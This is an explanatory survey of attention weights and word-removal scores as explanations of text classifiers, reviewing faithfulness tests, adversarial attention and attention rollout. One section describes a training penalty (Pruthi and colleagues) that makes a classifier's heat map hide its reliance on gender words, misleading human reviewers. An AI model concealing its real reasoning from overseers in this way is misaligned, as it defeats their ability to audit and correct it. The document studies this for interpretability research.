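# Attention weights and word-removal scores as explanations of language models, and how adversarial attacks test them

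## Importance scores and what it means for one to be right

An importance score is a number meant to measure how much one word in a text contributed to a language model's output. Developers and users read these scores to find out why a model answered as it did, usually in a heat map that shades each word by its score. The model may be a large one that generates text word by word, but most research on these scores has used text classifiers, which give a passage a probability for each of a few fixed labels. A common test case is the sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative.

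*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of over 110 explanation methods for natural language processing (NLP), uses the example review "This movie is great. I love it." Suppose a classifier labels it positive, and an explanation method gives 0.40 to "great", 0.35 to "love" and 0.05 to each of the other five words. Anyone who offers these scores as an explanation claims that "great" counted for slightly more than "love" in the classifier's decision, and that both counted for far more than "movie". This claim is about the classifier, and knowing that "great" is praise doesn't show that the classifier used the word. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) also treats heat maps as testable claims.

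### Where the numbers come from

Attention weights are a by-product of the model's own computation. In the classifiers that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied, the network first turns the word at each position i into a list of numbers hᵢ, its representation. The attention layer compares each hᵢ with a further list of numbers, the query, to get a raw score sᵢ. A function called the softmax turns the raw scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the representations:

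aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A last layer then turns the weighted sum into a probability for each label. The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so they can look like shares of responsibility. But Jain and Wallace mostly used networks that process the whole text in both directions before the attention layer, so the representation at "great" also carries information about its neighbours. A large weight therefore applies to a position, and only loosely to the word there.

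A removal score measures how much deleting or masking a word changes the model's output. The simplest version, leave-one-out, does this one word at a time. A gradient score measures how fast the output changes as the word's numerical representation changes very slightly.

These procedures measure different things, so they may rank the words of a review differently. When they do, judging the rankings requires a definition of a correct score.

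### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two standards that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that an explanation can have either one without the other. A printout of every parameter in the network would be perfectly faithful but incomprehensible to readers. An explanation made by asking people which words they would rely on would be convincing but have no connection to the model.

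Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model actually reached its prediction. An explanation can also help people do their jobs without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heat maps and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model makes predictions.

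Models can also depart a long way from what a person would do. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a network to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. They then replaced every question with an empty string. The network kept its original answer on 64.0% of the items, where random choice among four options would match it about a quarter of the time. A faithful heat map for many of these items might leave the question almost unshaded, and most people would conclude that the heat map was broken. (An empty question is itself a strange input for this network, so the experiment does not reveal exactly what the network uses when the question is there.)

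When a heat map looks wrong, for example because it shades "the" and "a" in a film review, the explanation method may have failed, or the classifier may really depend on those words because of some accident in its training data. To tell which, we would need to know what the classifier relies on, which is what the heat map was supposed to show. Access to the parameters does not help much, because nobody can yet work out a decision process from millions of them. Human judges cannot settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need the explanations.

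There are exceptions, but researchers have to construct them. They can apply an explanation method to a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree, or they can rig the data. In a design that Lyu and colleagues describe, the experimenter first reassigns the labels of a set of reviews at random, so that nothing in the texts predicts them, and then changes every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the others. Any classifier that beats chance on this data must be using the articles, and a faithful heat map must shade them. However, a method may pass on a rigged task and still fail on natural text, where a classifier can draw on many clues.

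Everywhere else the tests are indirect, and each depends on some assumption about how models work. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three in the literature:

- **Two models that make the same predictions work in the same way.** If so, a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues reject this, since different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by different steps.
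- **On similar inputs, a model that gives similar outputs has reached them in a similar way.** If so, the explanations should be similar too. Lyu and colleagues answer that an image classifier could recognise one cat by its body shape and a nearly identical cat by its ears.
- **Each word contributes independently of the others.** If so, deleting the words with the highest scores should change the output most. A review that says "not great" is enough to show the trouble.

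Because these assumptions are shaky, verdicts that rest on any one of them are shaky too. Most of the tests can count against a method but can't show that it is faithful, because they check only a necessary condition. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation simplifies the model and so must misdescribe it on some inputs, which means a researcher can "disprove" any method with enough effort. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and kinds of input.

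### Agreement and validity

"The model's reasoning process" is hard to measure, and Lyu and colleagues (2024) found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose a definition based only on interventions, meaning deliberate changes to the input or to the model's internal state. They call a set of scores faithful for a given model, family of interventions and tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions.

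*Agreement* requires the scores to predict what the interventions do. Let the predicted change be the one implied by the scores alone, and the observed change the one that appears when somebody runs the model on the altered input. Both refer to the logit, the raw score of an output before a softmax converts it into a probability. The condition is

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Suppose the score for "great" implies that masking the word will lower the logit for "positive" by 1.5. If the logit falls by 1.4, the score is off by 0.1, which is within a tolerance of 0.2.

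*Validity* requires that the model's training covered such interventions, either because it included inputs altered in this way or because the developers explicitly regularised the model for them. If a classifier was trained only on complete sentences, its output on "This movie is . I love it." is an extrapolation, and the drop in probability may reflect the odd gap as much as the absence of "great".

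Under this definition, removal scores on ordinary models have a validity problem, and gradient scores have an agreement problem because they describe the effect of a vanishingly small change, while the user usually wants to know what happens without the word. Madsen and colleagues say that ordinary training does not guarantee that such scores are right, but they do not say that the scores are always wrong.

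A removal score automatically agrees with the removal that produced it, because the predicted and observed changes are the same number. Agreement tests the score only when the intervention is a different one, such as masking "great" and "love" together and comparing the result with the sum of their scores. An attention weight does not by itself predict any change in the logit, so it can be checked against an observed change only after someone supplies a rule for converting weights into predicted changes.

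The definition is usefully graded, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, because one can report the tolerance and the interventions for which a method satisfies it. Madsen and colleagues, who proposed the definition, also built a model that suits it. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked words, so it receives masked inputs during training. The four interpretability metrics they track concern the topics represented inside the model, not its word scores, so the case for the word scores rests mainly on the argument about training.

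### Three things called adversarial

Attacks on models offer another way to test scores. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. For a classifier f and an input x, it is an input x′ such that

S(x, x′) ≥ θ and f(x) ≠ f(x′)

where S measures similarity and θ is a threshold fixed in advance. In words, the two texts are close enough and the predictions differ. If changing "movie" to "film" turned the prediction for the review above to negative, the new text would be an adversarial example, and a heat map that put "movie" near the bottom would look doubtful (though "film" might have brought in an influence of its own).

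The choice of S matters a great deal. Manna and Sett use attacks that swap in near-synonyms, attacks that alter spelling, and attacks that change names, places or numbers, each with its own limits on what counts as similar. The definition does not include the correct label. If a loose threshold lets an attack replace "great" with "dull", the changed prediction is correct and reveals no flaw in the classifier.

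The literature uses "adversarial" for two other procedures as well, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what an experiment found.

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | A few words or characters of the input | The input's general sense or form, by some measure | The prediction flips |
| Explanation attack | A few words or characters of the input | The input's general sense or form, and the prediction | The importance scores change a lot |
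| Adversarial attention distribution | The attention weights inside the model | The input, and very nearly the prediction | The new weights differ greatly from the model's own |

An adversarial example and an explanation attack can both swap one word for another, but researchers expect opposite things of the scores. Manna and Sett argue that when the prediction flips, the model must have processed the two texts differently, so faithful scores should differ too. They call the distance between the two sets of scores adversarial sensitivity. When the prediction stays the same, researchers who run explanation attacks expect the scores to stay the same as well. Ju and colleagues object that the model may still have processed the two texts differently, in which case faithful scores should change.

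An adversarial attention distribution changes the model's attention weights and leaves the text as it is. Jain and Wallace took a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", for which the model's own weights highlight "waste". They replaced these with weights constructed to highlight "was" and got effectively the same output, 0.01. They concluded that the original heat map is misleading, which Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace's conclusion concerns the link between weights and output, and does not show whether rewording the review could fool the classifier.

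### Comparing two rankings

Many of these experiments have to say how far two sets of scores differ. Since an attention weight and a change in probability are on different scales, researchers often compare only the order in which the scores put the words. A rank correlation expresses the match as a number from −1 to 1. The version Jain and Wallace use, Kendall's τ (tau), takes every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. With no ties,

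τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

For three words from the review, attention weights give the ranking "great", "love", "movie", and removal scores give "love", "great", "movie". The rankings put "great" and "love" in opposite orders but put the two pairs that include "movie" in the same order, so Kendall's τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings would give 1, and a complete reversal would give −1. A value of 0 means that the rankings have no overall tendency to match.

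For the "waste of time" review, Jain and Wallace report a τ of 0.29 between attention weights and gradient scores. Ignoring ties, this means the two methods put about 65 of every 100 pairs of words in the same order and 35 in the opposite order. Unrelated rankings would, on average, split the pairs evenly. Because τ depends only on the order of the scores and not their size, a swap between two negligible words lowers it as much as a swap between the top two. In a long review, where most words barely matter, two methods can agree entirely on the few that do and still have a low τ.

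## Changing the attention weights of a model with one attention layer

The dispute over attention weights began with recurrent classifiers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Most of these experiments used a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer that combines the representations from each position. Each position therefore has one weight, and a researcher can change the weights by hand, rerun the last layer and see how this affects the output.

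Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other importance scores, and swapping them for very different weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, news and newsgroup topics, hospital discharge summaries, question answering, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither).

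### Agreement with gradient and leave-one-out scores

For every test text, Jain and Wallace computed Kendall's τ between the attention weights and the gradient scores, and between the attention weights and the leave-one-out scores. They held the attention weights fixed while computing the gradients, so a word's gradient score measures how the output responds to that word at the weight shown in the heat map. The table gives the average τ for five of their datasets. Cells with two figures give one for each of the classifier's two labels.

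| Dataset | Recurrent network: weights and gradient scores | Recurrent network: weights and leave-one-out | Averaging network: weights and gradient scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
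| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

(The figures come from a revised version of the paper. Those that Jain and Wallace published at the conference differ somewhat, with the same general pattern.)

The average for the recurrent network is below 0.5 on every dataset. The "averaging network" in the last column has no recurrent part and computes each representation from one word alone. Its attention weights agree much better with the gradient scores, so Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network's low agreement comes from how it mixes the words before the attention layer.

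Jain and Wallace concede that noise from unimportant words may lower τ, but they doubt that it explains the result. The same noise should also lower the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores, yet on average these agree with each other better than either agrees with the recurrent network's attention weights, by roughly 0.2 to 0.25. The noise should lower agreement for the averaging network too. Jain and Wallace leave open whether the scores agree on the top few words.

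They also concede that neither comparison score is a ground truth, and leave-one-out has faults of its own. Low agreement shows that at least one score is wrong about the words, but not which one. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who criticized most of the paper, still found this part convincing.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) later tested the suspicion about the recurrent network directly in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. They compared the attention weights with gradient scores for the words and with gradient scores for the representations that the attention layer combines. On IMDB, the average τ was 0.36 for the words and 0.77 for the representations; on SST, it was 0.25 and 0.80. They also measured how widely the influence on a single representation is spread over the words of the text, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The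 averages for the recurrent network were 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. The weights are thus a fair guide to which positions matter to the last layer, but a poor guide to which words matter, because the representation at each position depends on many words.

All of these comparisons concern how much a word matters. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) points out that a faithful score should also have the right direction. Attention weights are never negative, so a large weight on "dull" in a review that the classifier labels positive does not show whether the word pushed the classifier towards that label or away from it.

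### Swapping the weights

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace first shuffled the weights randomly among positions 100 times, keeping the text and the representations the same, and recorded the median change in the output. With two labels, this is the change in either label's probability. For the "waste of time" review, the median change was 0.006. In many texts, shuffling made little difference even when one position had a large weight.

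They then searched for adversarial attention distributions. To measure how far apart two sets of weights are, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets put all their weight on entirely different positions. If a two-word text has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping them gives a JSD of about 0.37. The search looks for k sets of weights a⁽¹⁾, …, a⁽ᵏ⁾ that solve

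maximise Σᵢ JSD(a⁽ⁱ⁾, a) + 1/(k(k−1)) Σᵢ<ⱼ JSD(a⁽ⁱ⁾, a⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to: the output under each a⁽ⁱ⁾ differs from the original output by at most ε

where a stands for the model's own weights. The first sum rewards distance from those weights, and the second rewards variety among the alternatives. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering.

For many texts, the search found weights at close to the maximum distance from the original ones. In Jain and Wallace's example heat maps, the new weights changed the output by 0.001 to 0.006.

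A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take a text of two words and let each representation be a single number. Because the recurrent network has already mixed the words, the two representations are nearly the same, say h₁ = 1.00 and h₂ = 0.98. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the attention layer outputs

0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.998

and after a swap it outputs

0.1 × 1.00 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.982

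The swap reverses the heat map and changes the output by 0.016. If each representation depended on its own word alone, with h₁ = 1.00 for "great" and h₂ = 0.10 for "movie", the same swap would change the output from 0.91 to 0.19. In general, the output can change by at most the gap between the largest and smallest representations multiplied by the share of the weight that moves (0.02 × 0.8 in the first case). Real representations are long lists of numbers, but the same arithmetic applies because the last layer in these classifiers reduces each list to one number per label before any other step.

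The tolerance also makes the search easier because it applies to the probability, which hardly moves near 0 or 1 even when the logit, the raw score behind it, changes. Raising the logit from 5 to 8, for example, only raises the probability from 0.993 to 0.9997, a change within the 0.01 tolerance. Two outputs from a confident classifier can therefore count as the same even if they reflect quite different amounts of evidence.

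The attack mostly failed on discharge summaries that the classifier labeled as indicating diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the classifier needs the representations at those positions. They call this an exception, but it means that whether the attack succeeds depends on the task and even on the label, and can't be inferred just from a model having an attention layer.

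### Setting the largest weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the representations entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those representations relate to particular words. To erase a representation, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 again, and reran the last layer. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink to sizes that the last layer had not been trained on.

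Serrano and Smith's classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten labels. The main ones were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combines the words of each sentence and a second that combines the sentences. Serrano and Smith altered only the second layer, which typically covers ten sentences or fewer. Erasing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted label for only about 9% to 14% of the documents, depending on the dataset. For comparison, they also erased a randomly chosen sentence. When only one of the two erasures changed the label, it was usually the erasure of the sentence with the largest weight, so ranking sentences by weight is better than chance.

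The low rate of flips is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier could be using the top sentence and still give the same answer without it. Serrano and Smith note that a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify its topic.

Their comparison of rankings avoids much of this problem, because the redundancy is the same for every ranking. They erased representations from the top of a ranking downwards until the label changed, and counted the removals. With a good ranking, the label should change after only a few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each attention weight varies, and with ranking by the product of the two.

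Serrano and Smith compared the two orders on 16 classifiers that had a recurrent or convolutional network before the attention layer. The convolutional network mixes each word with only its two neighbours on either side. For ten of the classifiers, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. For all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Serrano and Smith do not claim that the gradient order is the right one, but if removing a shorter list of representations changes the label, the attention weights did not rank the representations that the decision depended on at the top.

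The amount of mixing between words again made a large difference. In classifiers with one attention layer over all the words, a recurrent network often kept its decision until a large fraction of the representations had been removed. With a convolutional network, the label changed much sooner. With no mixing, it changed sooner still, and the attention weights then did about as well as the gradients or better. This fits the result of Jain and Wallace, who used a different kind of test and found better agreement for their averaging network.

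### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the alternative weights in Jain and Wallace's search do not belong to any model. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others, but the search sets the weights directly and separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens (words and punctuation marks), so the search can adjust 179 numbers and has to preserve only one output. It would be surprising if it failed. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

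Jain and Wallace disagree more deeply with Wiegreffe and Pinter about what the existence of a second heat map proves. In the "waste of time" example, Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention weights offer an explanation, which nobody should expect to be the only one.

The answer works for some texts. In "This movie is great. I love it.", a classifier might need only one of "great" and "love", so a heat map that highlights the first and another that highlights the second could both be correct, though incomplete. Jain and Wallace say that a model should then highlight both words, although they allow that some users may be content with a sufficient explanation. But the answer doesn't help with "was". A heat map that highlights "was" goes with the same output only because the representation at that position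 already contains information from the neighbouring words. If the output is the same whether the map highlights "waste" or "was", any reason to prefer the first map must come from something other than the output.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some writers on explainable AI ask only for a plausible account of a decision, which other plausible accounts don't undermine. They accept that it makes sense to require a single possible explanation if it is supposed to show how the model gets from input to output. Faithfulness concerns this second kind of explanation, for which they offer tests rather than a general verdict. Their experiments use only recurrent classifiers with two labels.

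Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether a classifier needs attention at all. They trained a copy of each classifier with equal attention weights on every position. On the two news and newsgroup datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, with 1 as the best value) fell by less than 0.01. When equal weights work nearly as well, it is unsurprising that other weights give the same output, so they dropped both datasets. They kept SST, where the loss was also small, as a borderline case.

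A second test measures ordinary variation. They trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values and compared the attention weights. On SST the weights were similar from one network to the next. For discharge summaries without diabetes they already varied widely, so the large distances that Jain and Wallace found there are less impressive. (Equally accurate networks may work in different ways, so this variation does not show that any one heat map is unfaithful to its own network.)

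For their third test, they built a simple classifier that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and forced it to combine the words using attention weights from elsewhere. If the recurrent network's weights contain information about the words, they should help this simpler classifier. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Classifier and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
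| Recurrent network, weights it learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word classifier, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word classifier, weights it learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word classifier, recurrent network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word classifier, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

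On all four datasets, the simpler classifier did better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the recurrent network's weights are not arbitrary, but it does not show that they are faithful, because it measures how useful they are to a different model. The recurrent network had also processed the whole text before it assigned them. It might, for example, put weight mainly on the words that fit the label it is about to predict, in which case the weights would give the simpler classifier information about that prediction.

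### Networks trained to have different weights

The adversarial weights in the table's last row come from the experiment that Wiegreffe and Pinter regard as the fair version of the attack. They trained a whole new network to give the same outputs as the original with different attention weights, using the loss

difference in output − λ × KL(new weights ‖ original weights)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two sets of attention weights, and λ sets how much training rewards that distance. This network has to produce its own attention weights, using the same parameters for all texts.

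The attempt succeeded more often than the title *Attention is not not Explanation* suggests. On IMDB, the new network reached an average JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905 against the original network's 0.902. On SST, it reached a JSD of 0.623 with an F1 score of 0.815 against 0.831. On the diabetes data, it reached a JSD of 0.409 with no loss in F1 score, but at a JSD of 0.646 its F1 score had fallen from 0.775 to 0.690, below that of the network with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights are easy to manipulate, but considerably less so than the text-by-text search had suggested.

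The same adversarial weights did badly in the word-by-word classifier. On IMDB, it scored 0.700 with them and 0.863 with equal weights. The anemia data are an exception, perhaps because the adversarial weights there stayed closer to the original ones. On IMDB, then, the new network classifies reviews as well as the old one even though its weights are mostly on words that are of little use by themselves. It must be getting the useful information to those positions in some other way.

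Meister and colleagues found similar results. When they reused an ordinary network's parameters and optimised for different attention weights, accuracy on IMDB fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they retrained the whole network, accuracy stayed at 0.90 with attention weights just as far from the original. They infer that the retrained network moves information to the positions where the new weights are high. These results partly support both sides. The original network depended on its attention weights more than the text-by-text search suggested, but an equally accurate network can have a very different heat map.

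Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, turned this into a practical worry. They too thought it unsurprising that a search could find other weights for a finished model, and pointed out that nobody would ever see those weights in a heat map. They asked instead whether a developer could train a model whose real heat map hides its reliance on certain words. Let mᵢ be 1 if the word at position i is one to hide and 0 if it is not. The training then adds the penalty

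−λ log(1 − Σᵢ aᵢmᵢ)

The sum is the share of attention on the hidden words. The penalty is zero when this share is 0 and grows without limit as the share approaches 1.

In one task, a classifier had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender became a useful clue. An ordinary recurrent classifier put 50.3% of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr." and was right 96.4% of the time. The classifier trained with the penalty put 0.08% of its attention on them, with the same accuracy. A classifier that never saw the gender words reached 93.3%, so the penalised one was presumably still using them.

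That gap is only three points, but a second task gives stronger evidence. The label was the gender of the pronouns in a biography. A recurrent classifier scored 63.3% without the pronouns and 100% with them. It still scored 100% when the penalty reduced its attention on the pronouns from 96.8% to less than a millionth of one per cent.

The method did not always work. When the task was to judge the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, training the recurrent classifier to put little attention on the review lowered its accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%. In a task with reference letters, the strongest penalty lowered its accuracy to 74.2%, about the same as a classifier that could not see the students' ranks (74.7%). The penalized classifier may have stopped using the ranks, in which case its low attention to them would accurately reflect how it made its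 predictions.

After training, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero, and the recurrent classifier still got over 99% of the biographies right. It could do this because the representations of neighbouring words also contained information about the pronouns, as in the calculation with 1.00 and 0.98.

A classifier without a recurrent network cannot pass information between positions in this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when the attention weights on the pronouns were set to zero. When those weights were small but not zero, it could still use the pronouns because training had made their representations larger. A weight of 0.01 on a representation of size 50 contributes 0.5 to the sum, while a weight of 0.99 on one of size 0.1 contributes 0.099. So attention weights can mislead even when information doesn't move between positions, because each position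 contributes its weight multiplied by its representation, and a heat map shows only the weights.

The penalised weights also misled people. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students attention heat maps for surgeon-or-physician predictions, 50 for each kind of attention, and asked whether gender had influenced the prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the examples with the ordinary weights and for none with the penalised weights. They also rated the penalised maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4. Weights from the training method of Wiegreffe and Pinter hid the role of gender equally well but were rated 1.00, because they usually put all the attention on one uninformative word. Three participants are very few, though they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

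Most of this evidence is about classifiers, but Pruthi and colleagues also tried recurrent models that generate text. When the task was to reverse a sequence, each output word came from a known input word. The penalty cut the attention on that word from 94.1% to 0.01%, but accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%. Without any attention, the model reached 84.1%. In English–German translation, cutting the attention on the corresponding source words from 20.6% to 7.0% lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 23.7, and cutting it to 1.1% lowered the score to 20.6.

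These results mean that a regulator or customer who receives a heat map from a developer cannot treat it as proof that the model ignores a particular word, unless they also know how the developer trained the model. The results do not show that ordinary training produces misleading weights.

After these experiments, part of each side's case stands. Jain and Wallace were right that in recurrent classifiers the weights do not reliably rank the words as gradient or removal scores do, and that very different weights can accompany the same predictions. The second claim now has the support of their critics, who showed it with complete trained networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that a second heat map does not by itself refute the first, and that ordinary training tends to put weight on words that carry information about the label. They also tell researchers who want the one true, faithful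 account of a prediction to be wary of attention weights, which leaves little to separate the two papers on faithfulness for this kind of network. The blanket statement that attention is not explanation goes too far, given how differently the diabetes summaries and the networks without mixing behaved. (For transformers, Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, dispute the formal arguments against attention.)

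### Sparse weights and other repairs

The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a heat map always includes many faintly shaded words. Some researchers have replaced it with functions that do produce zeros, hoping that the few remaining words would be the ones that matter. One of these functions, sparsemax, picks the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the raw scores. A softmax turns raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sparsemax turns them into 1, 0 and 0.

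Meister and colleagues found that sparse attention makes the weights agree more closely with the gradient scores of the representations, but not consistently with those of the words. In recurrent classifiers with sparsemax, the average τ between the weights and the representations' scores rose to 0.97 or 0.98 on all three datasets. Some of this agreement is automatic, since a representation with zero weight contributes nothing to the sum. The average τ between the weights and the words' scores fell from 0.36 to 0.31 on IMDB, barely changed on 20 Newsgroups and rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on SST.

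Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity may even make attention less useful as an explanation, but their evidence is mixed. Their plot shows agreement falling steadily as the weights become sparser, but it covers only IMDB. They also say that the words' influence on the output becomes more spread out as sparsity increases, but the negative correlations they report would mean the opposite. They mention that Treviso and Martins (2020) found sparse attention helpful under a different measure. Their safer conclusion is that nobody should assume sparse attention is more faithful without testing it.

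Other methods try to reduce the mixing itself. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Snajder (2020) argue that weights can be faithful only if they fall mostly on words relevant to the decision, and they add a word-level training objective to tie each representation more closely to its own word. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) changed the recurrent network so that its representations repeat less of one another's content, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). Reducing mixing is a sensible approach because attention weights are much better explanations in networks with little or no mixing.

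Training the weights to match human judgement is a less promising route to faithfulness. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), this training made heat maps of the weights more plausible but not faithful. People preferred the heat maps made with this training in 34.7% of comparisons and those made without it in 18.0%, and called the rest a draw. But when the researchers checked words from the highest trained weight to the lowest, they had to check about 17 on average to find the most influential one, more than if they had checked in random order.

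Some later researchers accept this and aim only for plausibility. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) still uses recurrent networks because, in preliminary experiments with models like BERT, a transformer with many attention layers, no single layer or head seemed likely to provide plausible explanations.

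## Attention weights in transformers with many layers and heads

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute had a single attention layer, so each position had one weight. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, use attention in every layer. Each layer has several heads, which calculate attention separately and in parallel, and within a head every position has its own query. For a text of n tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), one head produces a table of n × n weights, in which row i shows how position i divides its attention among all the positions. BERT-base, the starting point for many text classifiers, has 12 layers of 12 heads. For a sentence of 15 tokens, it computes 144 tables of 225 weights, or 32,400 weights.

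A heat map needs one number per word, so somebody has to choose how to combine them. The simplest choice is to average over the heads, or over heads and layers. But the weights leave out part of the computation, because each layer adds the output of its attention to the representation that was already there:

new representation = old representation + attention output

The residual connection lets a word's information bypass attention, so the word can keep its influence at its own position even if no attention weight shows it. Information from different positions also mixes, as it does in a recurrent network, so after a few layers a large weight on the position of "movie" may be weak evidence that the word itself mattered.

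### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the weights back to the words. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the heads in each layer to get one table Wₗ. To account for the residual connection, it mixes this table half and half with the identity matrix I, which stands for every position keeping its own content. It then multiplies the results from the last layer down to the first:

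Aₗ = 0.5 Wₗ + 0.5 I

rollout = A_L × A_(L−1) × … × A₁

Take a model with two layers and one head, the text "great movie", and an output that depends on the final representation at "movie". In the first layer, this position puts 0.8 of its attention on "great" and 0.2 on itself. In the second, it puts 0.2 on "great" and 0.8 on itself. The position of "great" attends only to itself in both. A heat map of the last layer would give "great" a score of 0.2. After mixing with the identity, the weights at "movie" are 0.4 and 0.6 in the first layer and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second, and the rollout score for "great" is

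0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

Most of this comes from the second term. The position of "movie" already contains information about "great" after the first layer, and rollout counts this toward the score for "great".

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much could pass from a word to the output. A single path then contributes its smallest weight, rather than the product of its weights as in rollout. Flow takes much more computation than rollout. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by about 4 for rollout and about 16 for flow.

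They tested both methods on a small transformer with 6 layers of 8 heads, which they trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should base its prediction on "key", not "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time. They compared each method's scores with leave-one-out scores, which they computed by replacing each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word. The table gives the average Spearman correlation, another rank correlation, over 2,000 sentences.

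| Score | Up to layer 1 | Up to layer 3 | Up to layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights of that layer | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

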